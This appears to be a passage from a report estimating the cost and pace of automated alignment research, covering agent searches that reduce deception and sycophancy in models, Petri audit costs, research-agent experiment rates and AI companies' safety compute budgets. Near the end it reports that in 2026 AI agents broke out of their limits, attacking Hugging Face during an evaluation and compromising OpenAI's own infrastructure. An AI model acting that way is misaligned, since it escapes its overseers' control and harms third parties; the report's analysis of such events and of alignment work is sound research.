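The ten searches on separate failures used models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and commercial models are much larger. Chen and colleagues also ran searches on three larger models. Two were open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The third was an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. All three searches produced fewer methods per hour than the average search on a small model.

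### A week of search on two open models

For each open model, twelve Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for seven days, each with eight H100 GPUs. They worked on ten problems at once instead of one. Some, such as deception and sycophancy, were also in the small-model search, while others, such as self-harm and emotional reliance, were new.

| | Small models (average search) | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
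|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Hours | Up to 48 | 168 | 168 |
| Methods scored | 166 | 340 | 227 |
| Methods per agent-hour | 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Time per method, for one agent | 87 minutes | 5.9 hours | 8.9 hours |
| GPU-hours per method | 1 to 3 | 47 | 71 |
| Methods per year, if the team never stops | 30,000 | 17,700 | 11,800 |

The last four rows are this report's own calculations. They count each submitted model as one method variant, although an agent may have submitted several versions from one training run. For the two larger models, the GPU-hours include all the time the agents held their GPUs but exclude any separate GPUs used for scoring.

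Each agent took four to six times as long per method as in the small-model search, despite having eight times as many GPUs. Some of the extra time may have come from agents choosing to train for longer, since Chen and colleagues mention no 30-minute training limit for these runs. Scoring may also have delayed them. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the agents together submitted one trained model for scoring every 30 minutes on average, so a queue would have formed if scoring each one took longer than that.

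The yearly totals don't show how much more computing these methods needed than methods tested on small models. Each week-long run had about 16,100 GPU-hours available, enough for roughly 5,400 to 16,000 small-model methods at one to three GPU-hours each. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour and an agent costs $4 an hour, each run cost about $56,000 before scoring. This works out to about $166 per method on the 32-billion-parameter model and $249 on the 72-billion-parameter model, compared with $9 to $15 in the small-model search (own arithmetic).

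The slowdown looks smaller when measured by problems worked on instead of methods tried. Each large run spent 2,016 agent-hours on ten problems, while the ten small searches together took up to 2,400. Working on the problems jointly didn't cause serious conflicts between them, and both models ended the week safer on all ten. But minor trade-offs were common. On the 32-billion-parameter model, 135 of the 340 submissions made the model somewhat more likely to help with harmful tasks.

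### How Petri scores a model

A Petri audit starts with a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to test. An auditor model turns it into a specific scenario and plays the user. The auditor can also simulate tools, or go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then reads the transcript and rates it. For the small models, Chen and colleagues had the judge rate the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. On jailbreaks, a clear refusal scored 1, and concrete help with the harmful request scored 8 or more.

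Scoring a 32- or 72-billion-parameter model once took 548 conversations, which covered all ten problems. Separate benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 evaluation runs per model. This report counts the audit as one evaluation run, so a laboratory's yearly total would fall sharply if it switched from benchmarks to Petri, even if it did just as much testing. The two weeks of search took at least 310,000 conversations (own arithmetic), and probably more, because the published scores come from repeat audits.

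Chen and colleagues also changed the scoring formula, so that a method no longer scored zero for failing to improve one of the ten problems:

*score = (problems improved ÷ 10) × geometric mean of the headroom closed on those problems*

A method that closes 40% of the headroom on five problems and none on the other five scores 20%, the same as one that closes 20% on all ten. The best accepted methods scored 21.6% on the 32-billion-parameter model and 38.7% on the 72-billion-parameter model.

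The evaluator rejected a method, however high its score, if the resulting model had lost general ability, produced gibberish, got significantly worse on one of the ten problems, showed more signs of recognising a test, or refused more harmless requests. It rejected 73 of the 340 submissions on the smaller model and 90 of the 227 on the larger one, mostly for refusing too much. On the 72-billion-parameter model, each agent therefore produced an acceptable method only about every 15 hours (own arithmetic).

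Some of these verdicts were very close. The winning method on the 72-billion model passed the refusal check by 0.001 points on a ten-point scale, so another set of 548 conversations could have reversed the result. Smaller audits are even less precise. When Chen and colleagues audited small models with 100 conversations per method, the margin of error on deception was about 0.6 points either way, too wide to separate the winning method from one in the middle of the leaderboard. Halving a margin of error takes about four times as many conversations.

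### When evaluation costs more than training

Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the auditor typically uses the most tokens because it processes the full conversation history at every turn, while the judge processes the transcript only once. Token use therefore grows faster than conversation length, which Petri limits to 30 turns by default.

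The example below uses invented conversation lengths. Each turn adds 1,000 tokens, half of them written by the auditor, and the judge writes 500 tokens at the end. The assumed prices are $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

| | 5 turns | 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the auditor reads | 10,000 | 435,000 |
| Tokens the auditor writes | 2,500 | 15,000 |
| Tokens the judge reads | 5,000 | 30,000 |
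| Cost of one conversation | $0.09 | $1.63 |
| Cost of 548 conversations | About $50 | About $890 |

Training a small model for half an hour costs about $1.50, so a five-turn or 30-turn audit would cost far more than the training. For the larger models, the GPUs cost about $142 and $213 per method. A five-turn audit would cost less than that, and a 30-turn audit four to six times as much (own arithmetic). Chen and colleagues don't say how many turns these audits had. Providers often charge less for text a model has already read, which would reduce the cost of long conversations, but the example also leaves out the cost of running the target model.

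More GPUs may not make the audits faster either. Meridian Labs notes that the number of conversations that can run at once usually depends on the provider's rate limits rather than local computing power.

### Claude Sonnet 5 and the Opus 4.8 checkpoint

In the third large search, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, and the checkpoint scores 158. The checkpoint had received some initial training on alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together and used Petri for scoring. To keep each cycle cheap and fast, Chen and colleagues let Sonnet 5 create training data but not propose new training methods.

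In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions, and the best one closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8 closes 72% of that gap. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That procedure has to do much more than fix ten measured failures, so the comparison favors the agent.

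The 65% may also be slightly high, because it is the best of about 50 results on the audit used to choose the winner, and Chen and colleagues report no separate held-out test for this model. They didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Still, this is better evidence about commercial models than Wen and colleagues' failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4, because here the agent could try many solutions on the Claude model itself.

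The count of "over 50" doesn't quite match Chen and colleagues' published chart of the search. Its horizontal axis is labeled only up to 40, which suggests that it shows between 40 and 50 solutions. Some solutions may be missing because they lacked a usable score, as one of the 341 submissions on the 32-billion model did. Fifty solutions in 60 hours is 0.83 an hour, or about 7,300 a year if the search never stopped. Forty would give about 5,800 a year (own arithmetic).

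A five-agent team in the small-model search scored about 3.5 solutions an hour, roughly four times the 0.83 an hour in this run. The rates per agent are harder to compare because Chen and colleagues don't say how many copies of Sonnet 5 took part. If there was only one, it was slightly faster than each small-model agent. If there were twelve, as in the other large runs, each scored only 0.07 solutions an hour. They also don't report the number of GPUs or the number of conversations per score, so the cost per solution can't be estimated reliably.

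These 50 solutions also differed only in their training data, so they covered a narrower range than 50 methods in the main search. As with A3's rounds, a strict count of distinct experiments might be much lower.

### Failures that take days to appear

All of these searches relied on fairly quick feedback. Chen and colleagues warn that some harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. They don't expect alignment research to stop, but they worry it could progress more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

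Suppose a failure appears in 5% of three-day runs. A researcher would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $4 per agent-hour, scoring one method once would cost about $17,000. All 59 runs could happen at the same time, but they would still take three days, so an agent that waits for each score before choosing its next method could complete about 120 cycles a year, compared with about 6,000 in the small-model search (own arithmetic, on invented figures). Adding agents would increase the number of methods tried, but each agent would still have to wait three days for each score.

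This argument is about future failures, and none of the experiments tested it. Capability research may slow down too, since teaching a model to do week-long tasks also requires long runs. But researchers can learn something about ability from almost every attempt at a task, while a rare failure doesn't appear in most runs. Alignment research therefore seems most likely to be at a disadvantage when failures are both slow to appear and rare. If a slow failure were common enough to appear in half of all three-day runs, five runs would give a 97% chance of seeing it.

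Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast whether a method will work, so that only the most promising methods get an expensive test. Suppose 10 of 100 methods work and each test costs $17,000. Testing all of them would cost $1.7 million, or $170,000 per working method. If a forecaster picked 30 methods, including 8 that work, the tests would cost $510,000, or about $64,000 per working method (own arithmetic, on invented figures). The laboratory would run 70 fewer experiments but miss two working methods.

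The proposal builds on *Predicting empirical AI research outcomes with language models* (2025), an earlier paper by Wen, Chen and others. Chen and colleagues did not build or test a forecaster for alignment experiments, so their study gives no direct evidence that one would work.

Their Petri audits of methods from different parts of the leaderboard give some indirect evidence, because they show how well a cheaper test predicts a more expensive one. On deception, the winner did no better than a method from the middle. Both scored below 6, while lower-ranked methods did worse, with 7.0 at the 10th percentile and 8.1 near the bottom. The benchmarks could therefore be used to identify the weak methods, but not the best of the good ones. That might be enough to save a lot of money on long tests, although these Petri conversations lasted only three turns and may be poor evidence about failures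 that take days to appear.

Simple features of a method predicted its score poorly. In seven of the ten small-model searches, the size of the training set had almost no relationship with the score. More complex methods scored higher, but mostly because they came later in the search, and the relationship weakened or reversed among methods from the same stage. A forecaster would have to judge how a method works, which is much harder than measuring its complexity or the size of its training set.

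## General machine-learning research agents with short and long runs

The alignment agents described so far mostly took between 87 minutes and nine hours per method. Agents for general machine-learning research vary much more, from an average of four minutes per experiment for one agent to 11 hours for another, mostly because their training runs differed in length.

### Autoresearch and its five-minute runs

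In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, released autoresearch, a small program in which a coding agent improves the training of a language model. As Karpathy (2026) describes it, the agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes and checks the validation loss, which is the model's prediction error on text it didn't train on. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another.

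The best-known run lasted about two days. Kahn's *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026).

At 700 experiments in two days, autoresearch would run about 128,000 a year (own arithmetic). But that pace is too fast for one GPU. SkyPilot's *Scaling Autoresearch* puts the default rate at about 12 an hour, or 576 in 48 hours, and Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* gives a similar figure of about 100 overnight. "Two days" may be approximate, since 700 runs at 12 an hour would take 58 hours. Some runs may also have crashed early, leaving time for more. Or Karpathy may have used more than one GPU, although Mentat's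 *autoresearch* says he rented only one. With eight GPUs, for example, the two-day run would have taken 384 GPU-hours instead of 48 (own arithmetic, on an invented number of GPUs).

For a single GPU, a measured rate is safer to use than the nominal 12 experiments an hour. The New Guard ran autoresearch on one smaller GPU and got 33 experiments in about three hours, or 11 an hour. That is about 96,000 a year, compared with 105,000 at the nominal rate (own arithmetic). Other users may get far fewer. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, left autoresearch running overnight on company data and got 37 experiments.

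Adding GPUs increases the number of experiments more than it speeds up progress. SkyPilot, which tested autoresearch with its own software, gave the agent 16 GPUs. The agent took about 8 hours to reach the same best loss that a simulated search running one experiment at a time reached in about 72. It was nine times faster but used 128 GPU-hours instead of 72 (own arithmetic), probably because the agent can't use the results of one experiment to choose others that start at the same time.

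Some of the changes autoresearch keeps may also have improved results only by luck. In a Hacker News thread started by simonpure, a commenter noticed that the last "kept improvement" in Karpathy's plot was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. This change counts as a successful experiment but provides no information about how to train a model.

### Ten weeks of longer runs

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, which redesigned an image-recognition network, submitted about 150 jobs in ten weeks and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. At that rate, it would submit about 780 jobs a year, roughly 1/160 of autoresearch's 128,000 (own arithmetic).

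The median training run lasted about 2.5 hours, 30 times as long as a five-minute run. Jobs started 11 hours apart on average, about 4.5 times the median run, because of idle time and a few very long runs (the longest took about six days). Together, these two factors account for a gap of about 135-fold. The rest comes from autoresearch's reported pace, which was slightly faster than one experiment every five minutes (own arithmetic).

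Safdar and Saadeldin chose to run one job at a time so the agent could tell which change caused each result. They could have run more experiments per year by running jobs in parallel, but the conclusions would have been less certain.

The slower agent had a much higher success rate. About a third of its ideas improved the network in the earlier phases, and 12% did in the last phase, which used a large image dataset. Autoresearch kept about 3% of its changes. The comparison is unfair to autoresearch because Karpathy had already tuned his model carefully, while the other agent began with a weak design. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that 160 times as many experiments would produce 160 times as much progress.

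Results from short runs on small models can also fail to hold for larger ones. When Safdar and Saadeldin moved their agent to a bigger network and a harder dataset, three of its earlier conclusions reversed. For example, turning off mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, had raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points on the small network, but turning it on raised accuracy by 0.77 points on the larger one. The agent didn't recheck these settings until its supervisors told it to. Karpathy's 20 changes did carry over to a larger model, but the 11% is their combined effect, so a few of them may have done nothing.

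### Reaching the same score with fewer experiments

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, tested whether an agent that chooses its experiments more carefully needs fewer of them. Autoresearch always builds on its current best version. PrimeScientist keeps a tree of alternative plans, some tested and some not, and decides after each result which branch to work on next. The chance of choosing a tested branch is proportional to

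*(average score of the branch)^α, where α = total budget ÷ remaining budget, up to a maximum of 10*

Suppose one branch averages 0.8 and another 0.4. At the start, α is 1 and the agent prefers the better branch by 2 to 1. With a quarter of the budget left, α is 4 and the preference is 16 to 1 (own arithmetic). The agent therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on its best ideas later.

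Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with their own version of the autoresearch loop, giving both the same number of tokens. In FIRE-Bench, agents try to rediscover published findings about AI, and in AutoLab they mostly try to make programs run faster. An attempt is one full cycle of coding, experiments and analysis, so it may include several training runs or none.

| Test | PrimeScientist: attempts | PrimeScientist: score | Autoresearch: attempts | Autoresearch: score |
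|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE-Bench, 12 tasks | 13.3 | 0.774 | 27.0 | 0.702 |
| AutoLab, 8 tasks | 10.0 | 0.482 | 17.5 | 0.443 |
| AutoLab, 6 tasks, three searches each | 21.6 | 0.436 | 28.4 | 0.436 |

The last row is the most reliable because the first two are based on only one search per task. It shows a saving of about a quarter at the same score, smaller than the halving on FIRE-Bench. The higher AutoLab score in the second row comes from a single task on which autoresearch scored zero. The two systems were level on the other seven tasks.

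PrimeScientist doesn't save tokens, because it uses them for planning instead, and Yu and colleagues did not match GPU time. Its value therefore depends on how much GPU time each experiment takes. Avoiding 13.7 attempts, as on FIRE-Bench, would save about one GPU-hour if each attempt took five minutes on one GPU. It would save about 220 GPU-hours if each attempt took 16 GPU-hours, the average for a job in the ten-week project (own arithmetic).

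*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit from cleverer search. It gave six agents 18 machine-learning tasks and a budget of 100 steps per run, where a step is one execution of the task's validation command. A simple autoresearch-style agent improved the starting methods by 0.192 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. The best of the other five, which uses a complicated tree search, improved them by 0.193. An agent based on Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that PrimeScientist also uses, tied for last.

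Zou and colleagues then built an agent that begins like autoresearch and branches out only when its score stops improving. It reached 0.208 with the same 100 steps. They designed it after seeing how the other agents did on these 18 tasks, so the gain might shrink on new tasks. But the result fits the pattern in the alignment searches, where late experiments added little. Simple hill-climbing works well until improvements become rare, when careful selection matters more.

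### Current budgets and the cost of a finished study

Each FML-bench validation run must finish within 40 minutes on one GPU, and a full run of 100 steps took 27 to 32 hours on average, depending on the agent. At that rate, one agent running continuously would complete about 27,000 to 32,000 steps a year (own arithmetic). Between 11% and 27% of the steps failed or broke a rule of the task, so there would be fewer usable results.

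*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models design experiments, limits each attempt at a problem to 40 hours of GPU time on one H100. The model under test proposes experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, compared with about 49 for the best human expert on each task. The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much GPU time as the model to reach the same score, although the uncertainty is wide (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

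However, the two counts use different units. Jaffe and Sherburn found that another strong model, Claude Fable 5.1, put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. In a side test, Claude Opus 4.8 did about three times as many training runs when it wrote its own code as when it used the separate coder, with nearly the same efficiency.

A TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, or about $12 per proposed experiment. About $100 of the $282 went to GPU time and the rest to model calls (own arithmetic). Model calls made up a far larger share of the cost than in the campaigns where agents mostly waited for jobs. Much of that spending may be avoidable, because in early tests the model that proposes experiments cost about a fifth as much when it better reused text it had already read.

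These runs end with a trained model or another scored result, not a paper. FML-bench provides data for estimating the cost of experiments by a system that does write papers, The AI Scientist v2. This system, the tree-search agent that scored 0.193, used 1.43 million tokens and 32 hours per 100-step run. At $3 per GPU-hour and $3 to $15 per million tokens, a run would cost about $100 to $120, or just over $1 per step (own arithmetic). The estimate excludes writing and checking a paper. The benchmark also fixed the number of steps, so the system might run more or fewer than 100 experiments for a paper of its own.

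### Rates that could carry over to alignment

| Agent | GPU-hours per experiment | Experiments per agent-hour | Experiments per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch on one GPU | 0.08 | 11 to 12 | 96,000 to 105,000 |
| FML-bench agents | 0.3 | 3.1 to 3.7 | 27,000 to 32,000 |
| Opus 5.5 on TasteVal | 1.7 | 0.5 | 4,300 |
| Ten-week architecture agent | 16 | 0.09 | 780 |

All the rates in this table are this report's own calculations, and the yearly totals assume the agent never stops. The TasteVal row also assumes 48 hours per run, the median for all the models tested. The yearly experiment counts differ by a factor of more than 100, but each agent would use between about 7,000 and 13,000 GPU-hours a year. The number of experiments an agent with roughly one GPU can run therefore depends mostly on the size of each experiment.

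Experiments on a model's behaviour are very unlikely to run at the autoresearch rate. Karpathy argues, in a post that Kahn quotes, that agents can improve any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". Validation loss easily meets that condition, but measuring sycophancy or deception takes several benchmarks or a set of long conversations. If training took five minutes and scoring took 30, an agent could finish at most 1.7 experiments an hour, or about 15,000 a year (own arithmetic, on invented figures). Faster training would hardly raise that number, because scoring would take up most of the time.

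The FML-bench rate is more plausible for narrow safety problems. The benchmark's tasks include fairness, privacy, robustness and unlearning (making a model forget specific information), and each has working code and a fixed metric. An alignment team with equally quick tests might run three experiments per agent-hour. Chen and colleagues' agents ran about 0.7 per agent-hour on small models, partly because they had to pass several benchmarks at once.

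The two slower rates are similar to those in alignment work. Opus 5.5's 0.5 experiments an hour is close to the small-model rate, and one of the TasteVal topics, making models resist adversarial prompts, is relevant to alignment. The ten-week agent's rate of 0.09 is close to the 0.11 methods per agent-hour in the search on a 72-billion-parameter model. That model needed about four times as many GPU-hours per method, so similar rates don't imply similar compute use.

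These rates don't measure how much an agent would learn on a problem without a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the metric and the validation data on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts, who had worked with the score visible, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, but it is large enough to matter for planning. On such a problem, an agent could run experiments at the same rate but need about twice as much computing to reach the same result. It would also have to build its own tests, as both models did in almost every run, and the older model's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

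## What AI companies plan to automate and how much compute alignment could get

The studies so far used few agents, mostly one to twelve. A large AI company can run thousands of agents at once, so the number of alignment experiments it could complete in a year depends heavily on how much of its computing capacity it gives to alignment.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its earlier goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

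The post sets no separate target for alignment. It describes one system that would advance both deep learning and alignment, and states that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". That may well be true, but it leaves open how many copies OpenAI would assign to alignment and how much compute they would get.

In OpenAI's research organization, agents already run for more hours than people work. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, up from less than one before June. That is about 25 agent-hours per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person (own arithmetic). The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, these amount to more than $150,000 and $1.75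 million per researcher (own arithmetic).

These agents mostly don't decide what to investigate. When OpenAI sorted their output by type of task, high-level planning was a tiny fraction. Writing code was the largest category in January and has grown since, as have technical help and the monitoring of runs.

People also still have to step in. Over six months, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Chen and colleagues' agents worked without such help, but they followed a fixed cycle. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, so its success rates may be too optimistic for open-ended research.

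In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing capacity also grew a lot over that period, so AI agents can't account for all of the increase.

OpenAI could also miss its 2028 date by choice. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the same weekend as the post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

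### Anthropic's measurements

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic published measurements of how much research its agents do, how closely it oversees them and how it divides its compute. The first measurement uses a scale from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

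Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. None had reached AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

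If Claude did its 26% share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, a project would take 74% of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times (own arithmetic). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside the company, so the number of experiments may not have increased eightfold.

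In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That many agents would make up 6,000 five-agent teams like those in the small-model searches. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives the company's headcount as roughly 5,300 at the end of September, which works out to between five and six agents per employee. OpenAI's figure works out to about one agent per person in its research organization, but the two companies may count agents differently.

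Neither the 26% nor the 30,000 is specific to alignment. Anthropic has projects devoted to automating alignment research, including projects by Wen and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, but these two used problems that can be scored automatically. The share of work that Claude leads might be well above 26% on such problems and well below it in other alignment research.

Outsiders can only partly check these claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined non-public data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's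 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Newer models still fall short of human employees on at least some research work. In November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to its *Our latest work*.

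### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a target date for an automated researcher, or the share of its research that agents do. It has described individual systems, including AlphaEvolve, a coding agent presented in 2025 that improves algorithms by repeatedly changing and testing them. AlphaEvolve sped up part of the code used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1%. This work automates AI research in general and isn't specific to alignment.

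DeepMind has the hardware for a large alignment programme. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 GPUs at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. One percent of the lower figure would be equivalent to 10,000 H100s, or about 88 million GPU-hours a year, worth about $260 million at $3 an hour (own arithmetic).

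### What happened to OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known pledge of compute for alignment. It set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The experiments by Burns and colleagues on weak-to-strong supervision came out of this effort.

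Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

OpenAI's promise covered only 20% of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, so even if OpenAI had kept it, that amount would be a smaller share of the company's compute today. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about threefold a year. If compute had grown at that rate since 2023, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the 2026 amount (own arithmetic). A pledge for future years would have to be a share of each year's compute to keep up with this growth.

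OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a current figure for the share of its compute that goes to alignment or safety. According to Epoch AI, it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but that covers the whole company, including serving customers.

### How much Anthropic spends on research compute

Anthropic's filings for its planned stock-market listing give the most useful recent figures. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how this divides:

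| Use, first half of 2026 | Spending |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion |

Doubling the last figure gives about $12 billion a year, but spending has risen quickly since June. Epoch AI puts the third-quarter total for all uses at nearly $10 billion, which the amended filing supports. Financial Express reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter. If training, research and internal use again made up two-thirds of the total, they were costing about $26 billion a year (own arithmetic).

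That sum covers much more than experiments, including the training of commercial models and Anthropic staff's use of Claude, some of which may be unrelated to research. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose the exact split.

Research also competes with paying customers for chips. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can provide. In the first half of the year, it earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving them (own calculation from the filing's figures). An extra dollar might earn less than the average, but the company still gives up considerable revenue when it uses chips for alignment.

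### The share that goes to safety

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work in the week of July 13 to 20, according to Mint. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it classified compute as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally, according to The Business Times. Compute is also an imperfect measure of safety effort, since some safety research relies more on people, Business Today reports.

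Anthropic gives no separate figure for alignment, and safety work can also include protection against misuse, such as stopping people from using a model to build weapons. If alignment receives between a third and all of the safety compute, its share of research compute is 2% to 6%. The true share could be higher because the counting was conservative. The data also cover only one week, and a single large training run could shift the percentages substantially.

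The two published percentages help to estimate how much safety compute goes to AI-driven work. If AI-driven research is part of the total that the 6% refers to, then:

*AI-driven share of safety compute = 12% × AI-driven share of all research compute ÷ 6%*

The result is always twice the AI-driven share of all research compute. If 10% of all research compute is AI-driven, for example, then 20% of safety compute is. Under this formula, AI-driven work can't use more than about half of all research compute, because beyond that it would account for more than 100% of safety compute (own arithmetic).

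Anthropic's published figures don't include the AI-driven share of safety compute. The 26% of work that Claude leads might be a rough guide, and would put that share at about half. However, that index measures work, not compute, and a person supervising one huge training run can use more compute than thousands of agents. At the $4 per agent-hour that Chen and colleagues report, 30,000 agents running all year would cost about $1.05 billion, or 4% of $26 billion (own arithmetic). Their experiments would add to that, so 20% is a reasonable middle assumption for safety, with 5% and 50% as the low and high cases.

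### A yearly budget for automated alignment experiments

Multiplying a company's yearly research compute by the alignment share and the automated share gives its yearly compute budget for automated alignment research. That budget has to cover running the agents as well as their experiments.

| Anthropic, per year (own arithmetic) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $12 billion | $26 billion | $26 billion |
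| Alignment share | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Alignment compute | $240 million | $780 million | $1.56 billion |
| Share used for automated experiments | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| **Yearly budget** | **$12 million** | **$156 million** | **$780 million** |

The high budget is 65 times the low one. Most of the uncertainty comes from the automated share, which varies tenfold and has the weakest evidence. The low case is rather unlikely, since it combines low values for both shares with first-half spending that Anthropic has already passed.

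Even $12 million is a lot by the standards of the published studies. The middle budget is roughly a thousand times the estimated cost of all of Chen and colleagues' small-model experiments. But a company would also test larger models, where each method costs far more.

The money may also buy more inside Anthropic than outside. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company keeps about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If that average applies to the tokens that research agents use, an hour of agent time that costs a customer $4 costs Anthropic about $0.60 (own arithmetic). The saving on GPU time is probably smaller, since Anthropic gets much of its capacity from other companies.

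These budgets could grow quickly. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once delivered. If two-thirds of that went to research and the middle shares in the table still applied, automated alignment experiments would get about $410 million a year (own arithmetic). But those contracts don't reserve any capacity for safety, and Anthropic can cancel one of the largest deals, with SpaceXAI, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The safety share could also rise or fall. Anthropic expects its published measurements to shift if companies agree to slow the development of the most capable models.

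### The pauses of 2026

Both companies restricted some of their training in 2026 after agents broke out of their limits. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provides containers, the isolated environments where agents run code during training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

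Until August 6, most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, measured by GPU use, was done to test the new safety and security measures, according to OpenAI. On August 7, early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led to further restrictions. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models.

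That increase offset about 85% of the loss. The percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in these workloads, and that total use fell by about 2% (own arithmetic). Pausing one model may therefore barely reduce the number of experiments a company runs, although it changes which models those experiments use. It also doesn't necessarily help alignment research, because researchers in any field can use the freed GPUs.

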